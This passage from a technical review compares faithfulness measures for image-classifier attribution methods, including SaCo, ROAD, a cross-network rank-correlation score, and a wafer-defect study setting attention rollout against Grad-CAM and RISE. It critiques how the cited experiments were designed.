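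| TransMM | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| ATTCAT (attention combined with token gradients) | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |

With ten groups, adding gradients to the last layer's attention raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining the layers without gradients raised it to 0.245. This agrees with the earlier finding that gradients contribute more than the product over layers.

CP-LRP's score is hard to distinguish from that of a random map, which does not fit its results in other tests. SaCo may favour smooth maps. If a method scores single pixels, each of the ten groups can be spread over the whole image, so removing any of them does similar damage. A map made of patches produces solid regions, and the effects of removing them differ more. The ranking also changes with the number of groups. ATTCAT comes sixth of the ten tested methods with five groups and second with twenty.

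SaCo correlates only weakly with the older measures, at 0.18 to 0.22. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that it captures what those measures miss, but a low correlation shows only that SaCo measures something different. Scoring random maps at zero isn't enough to show this either, since faithfulness correlation does the same and also gives nearly everything else zero. SaCo does at least separate the methods, but because it removes one group at a time, it can miss redundant evidence, as leave-one-out does.

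### Comparing scores from different networks

Most of these measures compare methods on one network. Comparing scores between networks is harder because missing pixels affect networks differently. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the single patch from each image whose removal did the most damage, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9% and ViT-B/16's from 81.4% to 57.9%. A deletion curve that falls more slowly on the ViT may therefore reflect the network rather than a worse map.

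*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) compared attribution methods on ResNet-50 and a ViT using ROAD, a deletion-based measure. Grad-CAM scored 0.12 with ResNet-50 and 0.02 with the ViT. Three other methods also scored 0.11 or 0.12 with ResNet-50 and 0.02 with the ViT, so the difference doesn't show that Grad-CAM in particular fails on transformers.

Hesse and colleagues designed a score for such comparisons. They first fine-tune each network on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out, so that a missing patch is no longer unusual. Then they delete one patch at a time and compute the rank correlation between the resulting drops in the logit and the patches' attribution scores. Only the order of the drops counts, so a difference in confidence alone cannot improve a network's score. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 took about seven hours. The score has the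 same weakness as SaCo with redundant evidence, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores combinations of patches.

### Reading the network's own operations

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li propose the native-readout hypothesis as a general rule for choosing a method. It predicts that a method is more faithful the more directly it uses the computations that produce a network's decision. Rollout uses a ViT's attention weights directly, while Grad-CAM estimates importance from gradients.

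The researchers tested this on 64 × 64 pixel maps of silicon wafers, which show where chips have failed. They trained four networks, three times each, to recognise nine patterns, such as a ring or a scratch. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three. On a deletion test, which sets pixels to zero and where a lower score is better, rollout averaged 0.211 over the three runs and Grad-CAM averaged 0.432 to 0.525, depending on the network. The table shows one run per network, with three comparisons.

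| Network and method | Pixels set to zero | Random order | RISE instead | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout was clearly better than a random order, while Grad-CAM hardly differed from one. All four networks scored about the same with RISE, so the gap comes from the attribution methods and not from what the networks learned. RISE also beat rollout without using the network's internals, but it needs 4,000 runs per image.

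The experiment doesn't show that directness explains rollout's lead. Swin-Tiny's final feature grid is only 2 × 2, and the Grad-CAM maps of the two convolutional networks mostly highlighted one quadrant regardless of the wafer. ViT-Tiny has 256 patches, so rollout could mark small defects that Grad-CAM could not.

To rule this out, Jia and his co-authors also applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny. It scored 0.492, about the same as a random order, and they concluded that directness matters. But they took the features from the last layer, and their example map is blank, "as expected for a non-CNN architecture". The zero gradients of the patch tokens would produce such a map, so the control appears to compare rollout with no explanation at all. A more useful control used only the class token's attention in the last layer and scored 0.367, so combining the layers does help on this task.

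Rollout's lead also depends on how the test removes pixels. Zero is a natural replacement because it represents the background in these maps. When the test blurred the pixels instead, ResNet18 had the best score and rollout fell to third. The same problem occurs with photographs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, and their ranking on a deletion test depended on what replaced the removed pixels. The rankings were equally unstable on a ViT.

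On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects, even the zero-fill ranking was different. Jia and co-authors started from pretrained networks and trained each one once. Grad-CAM's deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.413 on ResNet18, 0.509 on Swin-Tiny and 0.671 on DenseNet121, all better than RISE's. On ViT-Tiny, rollout scored 0.770, worse than RISE at 0.656. They suggest that Grad-CAM suits networks that keep a grid of features, whether these use convolution or attention. The good results on Swin-B in the August benchmark support this, but Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, which also keeps such a grid. Although rollout had the worst deletion score, its maps overlapped most with the defects outlined by people, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM.
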